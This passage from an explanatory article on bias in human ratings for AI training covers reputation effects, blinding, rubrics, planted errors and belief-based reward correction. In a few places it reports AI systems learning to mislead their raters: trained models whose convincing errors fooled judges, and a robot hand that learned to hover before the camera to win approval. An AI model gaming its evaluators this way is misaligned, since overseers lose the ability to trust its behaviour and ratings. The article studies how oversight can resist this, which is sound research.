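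Raters who use several chatbots every day may be better at telling which model wrote an answer, and a model judge might recognise patterns that people miss. Some model judges favour their own answers even when the names are hidden. Khan's five judges each ranked their own answers along with the others, so hiding the names could not rule out this bias.

The earlier example of a trusted and a distrusted model shows how much recognizing the source of an answer could matter. The rater expected answers worth 8 from the trusted model and 5 from the distrusted one. When the rater knew which model wrote each of two hard-to-judge answers, the trusted model's flawed answer (worth 4) beat the other model's sound one (worth 7) 86% of the time.

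Now suppose the rater can't tell the models apart and thinks each answer is equally likely to come from either. The weighted-average formula, applied to both possibilities, gives a rating of about 5.2 for the flawed answer and 6.8 for the sound one. The flawed answer then wins only 18% of the time. That rises to 38% if the rater recognises the models in 30% of such comparisons, and to 52% if the rater recognises them in half. Imperfect blinding can therefore still help a lot, but occasional recognition weakens it considerably.

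### When every answer comes from one model

When both answers in a comparison come from the same model, there is no difference in reputation for hiding its name to remove. Hiding the name may stop raters from thinking about a particular company, but they still know they are rating an AI and may expect its answers to be good. It also doesn't make convincing errors easier to spot, since the trained models' answers in Wen and colleagues' study misled judges who didn't know which version of the model had written them.

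A developer can at least hide the version. If raters know that some answers come from older or weaker models, they can't assume that every answer comes from the latest one. That could help keep their trust from growing with each announced update. However, the developer then pays for ratings of models it may no longer want to train.

The developer could also include answers written by people, and tell raters that some answers are human but not which ones. Suppose that raters expect AI answers to be worth 8 and human answers to be worth 5, and that one answer in five is human. Under the same formula, the rating of a hard-to-judge AI answer worth 4 would fall from 7.2 to 5.9, because the rater would suspect that a person had written it. The rating of an AI answer worth 8 would fall only from 8 to 7.8. The gap between the two ratings would more than double, which would make them more useful for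 training.

This works only if raters expect less from people than from AI. If they trust people more, they might become more lenient towards an answer that a person could have written. The change could also be small, since people in the fallacy experiment rated bad arguments about the same with an "AI" label as with no label. Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote each answer matters more when raters compare the two, because it removes the leniency that a "human" label produced in that experiment.

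Human answers could also help the developer measure any remaining bias. Raters could say whether they thought a person or an AI had written each answer, and the developer could compare how often they approved similar mistakes in answers they attributed to people and to AI. But a mistake might make a rater think a person wrote the answer. To avoid this, the developer could show another group of raters the same answers with randomly assigned "human" and "AI" labels, and explain the deception afterwards.

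If raters can easily pick out the human answers, they will know that all the others came from an AI. Human and AI answers often differ in length and style, and making them more alike could change their quality. The method is also expensive, since the developer has to pay people to write answers as well as rate them. The cost would be highest for difficult technical questions, where few people can write a good answer and raters are most likely to rely on what they expect of the model.

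## Other ways to reduce or correct the bias

Raters who can't see a model's name may still expect AI answers to be good, so hiding the name solves only part of the problem. A developer can also redesign the rating task, give raters more accurate information about the model, or adjust the ratings after collecting them. In experiments, some changes to the task have made people rely less on wrong AI answers, but the benefits have often been small or failed to last. The evidence for adjusting ratings afterward comes mostly from theory and simulated bias.

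A method that makes raters more suspicious will usually make them reject more correct answers too. A fair test of such a method therefore has to count false rejections as well as false acceptances.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. This is how often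 they identified the right ingredient to remove:

| Design | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse than people without an AI on questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, probably because accuracy fell on questions where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from these averages.

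The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. The freelancers in the earlier experiment also grew more confident in GPT-4's mistakes, even though they had answered first.

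Raters can attempt the user's request themselves before reading the model's response. This is feasible for a short tax question but not for a program that would take a week to write. Raters who get the answer wrong may also reject a correct one. A quicker option is for raters to list what a good answer must contain, then check the model's response against the list.

### Checking claims one by one

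A list of this kind is a simple rubric. The developer could also supply a rubric, have raters mark each claim in an answer as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, and calculate the score from those marks. This leaves less room for a halo effect, because the rater never gives an overall impression. It also makes it harder for raters to find two steps of an argument sound and assume the rest are too.

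Raters can miss errors even when they are asked narrow questions. Hosking and colleagues asked raters specifically about factual errors, and the raters missed most of the errors in assertive answers. In the emissions experiment, people checked one figure at a time but caught only 31% of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to detect. A rubric that stated the relevant rule might have helped them more than one that only asked whether the figure was correct.

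False alarms can also add up. Suppose a rater wrongly marks 3% of true claims as false and rejects any answer with a claim marked false. The rater will then reject 26% of correct answers that make ten claims. Requiring a second rater to confirm each problem would reduce this to about 1% if the two raters made mistakes independently. But if each rater catches 70% of false claims, both will catch only 49% of them.

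Making answers easier to check may also reduce the bias. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with a total of 731 people, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A rubric is therefore more likely to work if it directs the rater to the relevant page of a source or line of a program.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

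An AI assistant can make checking easier by finding sources, but raters may then trust it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much of an assistant's work raters should see. The raters judged the accuracy of sentences from Gemini models' answers. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

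Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different amounts of help. On those 280 sentences, the raters' accuracy depended on whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

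Showing raters only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. But seeing the AI's correct verdicts would have helped them more. Showing them two opposing arguments from the AI neither helped nor hurt.

Evidence alone raised accuracy across the 280 sentences to 73.3%, significantly above the group with no help ($p = 0.023$). But Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and even if none had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one p-value this low.

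They also used the AI's verdicts for the sentences where it was confident and people's majority votes for the rest. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the one with evidence. In a later round, individual raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. By then, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

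This study measured trust in an assistant, not in the model that wrote the sentences. A wrong verdict could also make a rater reject a true sentence, so false acceptance doesn't explain all of the lower accuracy. Still, the main pattern matches *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which also found that people relied too much on AI when checking facts. According to Jain and colleagues, retrieved passages avoided the problem in that study, while explanations arguing both sides made people rely on the AI too little.

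Raters may also ignore evidence if they have to click to see it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) asked participants to tick the information they had based each decision on. A developer could ask raters the same question to find approvals based only on an AI's verdict, although raters may not know or admit what influenced them.

### Planting known errors

A developer can test whether a new rating form reduces false acceptance by mixing answers with known errors into the ordinary ones, along with correct answers of similar length and difficulty. The ordinary answers alone often aren't enough, because nobody knows which of them are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of the flawed answers that raters approve, and the false rejection rate is the share of the correct ones that they reject.

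Measuring how often raters accept planted errors takes many ratings. If raters approve 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated false acceptance rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. The developer would need about 350 judgements of planted errors under each version of the form to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%.

The two rates can also correct an overall estimate of a model's quality. If raters approve a share $a$ of the model's ordinary answers, with a false acceptance rate $f$ and a false rejection rate $q$, the share of answers that are really wrong is

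$$e = \frac{1-q-a}{1-q-f}$$

Suppose raters approve 85% of answers, accept 45% of planted errors and reject 5% of correct answers. The formula gives an error rate of $0.10/0.50 = 20\%$, although the raters rejected only 15% of answers. This correction could make a ranking of models fairer if the developer measured both rates separately for each model. But it doesn't show which approved answers are wrong, so it can't correct individual training labels.

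The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the model's own. If raters accept 45% of the planted errors but 60% of the model's, its error rate in this example is 29%, not 20%. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, so a test made only of such errors would have made them look much more careful than they were. Planting too many errors can also make raters more alert, so they may do better on the test than usual.

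Testing with planted errors can show that a sensible-looking method has no clear benefit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. None of the first three groups differed significantly from the control group in false acceptance or false rejection.

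Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that identifying assumptions worked best, because that group accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than the "what if" group ($p = 0.008$). But the "what if" group had accepted the most, so this comparison doesn't show an improvement over doing nothing. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who identified assumptions had lower odds of a correct judgement than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). The assumptions group also had fewer people finish, 45 compared with 60 in the control group. The experimenters had assigned people to the groups in turn, so more people probably dropped out of the assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

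### Correcting what raters expect

If raters overestimate a model, the simplest remedy is to tell them how accurate it is. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but a rater believes it is right 98% of the time, and the rater's checks misjudge 15% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. When a check flags a problem, this rater should still think the answer is 90% likely to be correct, and will approve it. A rater who knows the model's true accuracy should put the probability at 41% and reject the answer. Out of 100 answers, the better-informed rater would catch 17 of the 20 wrong ones but would also reject 12 of the 80 correct ones.

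For a better model, telling raters its true accuracy may not be enough. In the earlier example, the model was right 90% of the time, and even a rater who knew this approved every wrong answer. The developer could ask raters to report what their check found separately from whether they think the answer is correct. It could also give them accuracy figures for particular kinds of question, which would be more useful than an overall average.

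*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Yin and colleagues in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. But more accurate beliefs don't always lead to better decisions. The paper also cites an experiment in which explaining a system's accuracy with analogies was not enough to make people rely on it appropriately.

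#### Telling people what happened

Another option is to let people learn from outcomes. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to estimate the chance that couples who had met through speed dating would go on a second date. People gave an estimate, saw a prediction from an AI that was about 79% accurate, and could then revise their estimate. After each case, some of them also learned whether the couple had gone on a second date.

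This feedback made people follow the AI more on average, but it also made their reactions more extreme. If someone first says 40% and the AI says 60%, a final answer of 70% goes beyond the AI's advice, while 30% moves away from it. Feedback increased the share of answers that went beyond the advice from 8.48% to 21.34%, and the share that moved away from 3.17% to 6.57%. People tended to move away after they had followed the AI on an earlier case and done worse than they would have on their own.

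Ahn and colleagues call these reactions overtrust and undertrust. But going beyond the advice isn't always a mistake, because an AI's prediction may be too cautious. In their data, the benefit declined only when people moved at least twice as far as the AI suggested. Feedback significantly reduced errors in the first of their two experiments but not in the second.

Shaw and Nave's results were more encouraging. In their chatbot experiment, combining feedback with payment made people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. One reason may be that feedback on a reasoning problem can show people exactly what they missed, whereas a couple's decision is partly luck, so the outcome is a less reliable sign of whether a prediction was good. A developer could give raters feedback after they judge a planted error, preferably with an explanation of the mistake.

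#### Showing raters how the model behaves

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and showing them examples of its current behaviour. As training continues, the developer would show new examples to keep raters' expectations up to date.

Their driving experiment supports the idea that examples change beliefs. After the videos, participants wrote down which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored these comments for how safe the car sounded. Comments from people who had seen the crash scored lower. But the safe drive and the crash were opposite extremes, chosen to make participants' beliefs differ. The experiment didn't test whether typical examples lead to better ratings or a better agent.

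A developer could manipulate raters by choosing which examples they see. Showing only successful drives would make raters more willing to approve risky behaviour, and showing only a competitor's failures would make them harsher on the competitor. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing raters from manipulating them by whether the examples are representative of how the agent really behaves. They recommend drawing examples from the agent's current version without filtering out the failures.

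A random sample of a model's answers can still mislead raters if it is small. Ten random answers from a model that is wrong 20% of the time have an 11% chance of containing no mistakes. Rare but serious failures may not appear even in a large sample, so the developer might need to add some deliberately and tell raters how often they occur. For language models, the developer should also point out the errors, because raters may otherwise mistake a polished wrong answer for a good one and trust the model more.

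### Adjusting for recorded expectations

A developer could also ask raters what they expect and correct for it later. Before seeing any answers, raters could estimate how many out of 100 the model would get right. If raters with different expectations then rate the same answer, the developer can use the weighted-average formula to work out how much weight they give to their expectations. In the earlier example of a hard-to-judge answer, a 3-point difference in expectation changed the rating by 2.4 points, so the weight is $2.4/3 = 0.8$. The developer can then reverse the formula to recover each rater's original impression.

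For comparisons, the developer could add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b(e_A - e_B)\big)$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the rater's expectations of the models behind the two answers, and $b$ measures how strongly expectations affect the choice. The developer would estimate $b$ along with the quality scores, then use only the quality scores to train the language model.

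It can be hard to tell whether raters prefer a respected model for the quality of its answers or for its name. Raters who expect less may also be more careful or know more about the subject, in which case adjusting for their expectations would wrongly remove some of the effect of their expertise from the ratings. Randomly changing the model names on some answers would solve both problems but would deceive the raters.

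The adjustment also can't make up for a rater's failure to check the answers. When both answers come from one model, $e_A$ equals $e_B$ and the extra term disappears. If the rater trusted the model so much that they read neither answer carefully, the formula corrects nothing and the error goes undetected.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer can give less weight to comparisons that are likely to be unreliable instead of correcting them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a person's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In its tests, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

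Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, estimate the reliability of each choice separately. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with a "rationality" parameter $\beta$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

A language model reads the prompt and both answers and estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold $\theta$ sets how high $D$ must be to lower the choice's weight $\beta$ substantially, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls. For example, with $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. If the reward model currently scores both answers equally, the first choice changes the scores about 55 times as much as the second.

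Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. For each question they paired the correct answer with one that reflected the bias, then simulated raters who usually chose the biased answer. This is how often the trained language models chose the correct answer on new questions:

| Biased choices for each correct choice | Same weight for every choice | Adjusted weights |
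|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, so training with adjusted weights improved it even when most of the labels were wrong. Its score on a test of general truthfulness did not fall significantly.

The method lets the language model's judgement outweigh the majority. When three choices favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer wins only if the $\beta$ of its choice is more than three times that of each biased choice. The method's success therefore depends on how well the language model recognises bias. Compared with equal weights, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for types of bias that the model identified more than 85% of the time, but by one point or less for those it identified less than 55% of the time.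 The method also needs some questions with known answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$.

Misplaced trust in a model may be especially hard to recognise. A textbook fallacy is visible in the answer the rater chose, but an approval looks the same whether the rater checked carefully or relied on a famous name. To tell these cases apart, the language model would need other information, such as the name on the screen, the time spent or the rater's stated expectation. Like the rater, it may also be biased towards the famous model.

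Lowering the weight of a suspect choice discards useful feedback whenever the suspicion is wrong. It can also override what people really want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but argue that the method applies only where psychologists have shown that people tend to make irrational choices. That defence is stronger for probability puzzles, which have correct answers, than for questions of taste.

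### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes keeping the mistaken rating but interpreting it differently. It begins with a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of an AI learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and the raters approved.

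Raters may approve of a robot hand hovering in front of the camera because it looks as if it is grasping an object. Ordinary training credits that approval to what the hand really did, so the AI learns to hover. Lang and Forré would credit it to what the raters thought they saw. The approval is then evidence that people like grasping, and hovering gets no reward because it involves no grasp.

To make this precise, they describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature $i$ has a value $v_i$ to the rater. If $b_i$ is how much of the feature the rater believes is present and $a_i$ is how much is really there, then

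$$\text{feedback} = \sum_i b_i v_i, \qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The developer uses the feedback and the rater's beliefs to solve for the values, then applies those values to what really happened. Suppose a rater gives a video 10 points because they believe it shows a successful grasp. Then $b = 1$, so a grasp must be worth 10 points. If the hand never touched the ball, $a = 0$, and the attempt was worth 0 points.

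#### When the values can be recovered

Lang and Forré give an example where the relevant features of computer code are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater reviews four programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. Any value for vulnerabilities would fit the feedback, including a positive one that rewards the AI for writing insecure code.

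Suppose we add a fifth program, with a vulnerability that the rater notices. The rater gives it −3 points, and gives 5 to the otherwise similar program with the hidden vulnerability, believing that one to be simply valid. Validity is then worth 5 points and a vulnerability −8, so the developer can work out that the program with the hidden vulnerability was really worth −3 too.

In general, the feedback determines what each behaviour is worth if adding and subtracting multiples of the rater's beliefs about all the examples they saw can reproduce the real features of every possible behaviour. Raters can therefore make mistakes, but they need to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Otherwise, different values may produce the same feedback but imply different things about how good some behaviour is.

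Prior knowledge can sometimes substitute for missing feedback. If the developer already knew that raters considered a vulnerability exactly as bad as a syntax error, the raters' feedback on the syntax errors they noticed would be enough to determine how bad they considered both.

A model's reputation could enter this method through the rater's beliefs. Suppose a valid program is worth 10 points and an invalid one 0, and raters can't check whether a particular program is valid. They might give it 9 points if it comes from a trusted model, because they think it is 90% likely to be valid, and 5 points if it comes from an unknown model, because they think it is 50% likely. Dividing each rating by that probability gives 10 in both cases, so the difference in reputation no longer distorts the value placed on a valid program. The developer still has to find out whether the program is valid, because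 neither rating contains that information.

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of them can work. The model must be flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true beliefs allow, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal representations of two language models. The first, a highly capable model, would represent what is actually in an answer. The second would represent what a human rater would notice, and could be an earlier version of the first or the same model instructed to think like a typical rater. The developer would learn the values from the second model's representations and apply them to the first model's representations.

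They did not test this proposal. Instructions to think like a human may change what a language model writes without changing its internal representations in the right way. An earlier version of the model may also have different blind spots from a person. The method requires an AI that can already detect flaws that raters miss, and such an AI could help raters directly by showing them evidence of those flaws, which would be easier to test.

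### How the methods compare

| Method | Part of the bias it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, or a forced delay | Accepting the AI's answer without thinking | Fewer wrong suggestions followed in one experiment (48% versus 64%), but no benefit in others | Time, and probably more rejection of correct answers |
| Checking claims against a rubric | Halo effects and skipped checks | Indirect, since people still miss many errors when asked narrow questions | Time, and false alarms that add up in long answers |
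| Evidence without a verdict | Deferring to an AI assistant | Helped new raters without detectable harm, but not practised ones | Less help when the assistant's verdict is right |
| Planted errors | Measures false acceptance and can correct overall error rates | Two planted-error experiments measured both kinds of mistake | Many extra ratings, and errors that must be realistic |
| Stating accuracy | Mistaken expectations | Changes trust, but doesn't reliably improve decisions | More rejection of correct answers if trust falls |
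| Outcome feedback | Mistaken expectations and careless checking | Mixed, with more extreme reactions in one study and better judgement in another that also paid people | Needs known answers |
| Representative examples | Mistaken beliefs about what an agent can do | Selected videos changed preferences, but nobody in that study saw typical ones | Regular new samples, and a risk of manipulation |
| Adjusting for recorded expectations | The effect of reputation on ratings | Follows from the statistical models | Needs varied labels, and can't recover skipped checks |
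| Giving suspect comparisons less weight | Choices that show signs of bias | Large gains with simulated biases unrelated to reputation | Loses good feedback and relies on another model's judgement |
| Crediting feedback to beliefs | Ratings based on a misunderstanding of what the AI did | Mathematical proof and worked examples | Needs a model of raters' beliefs and knowledge of what really happened |
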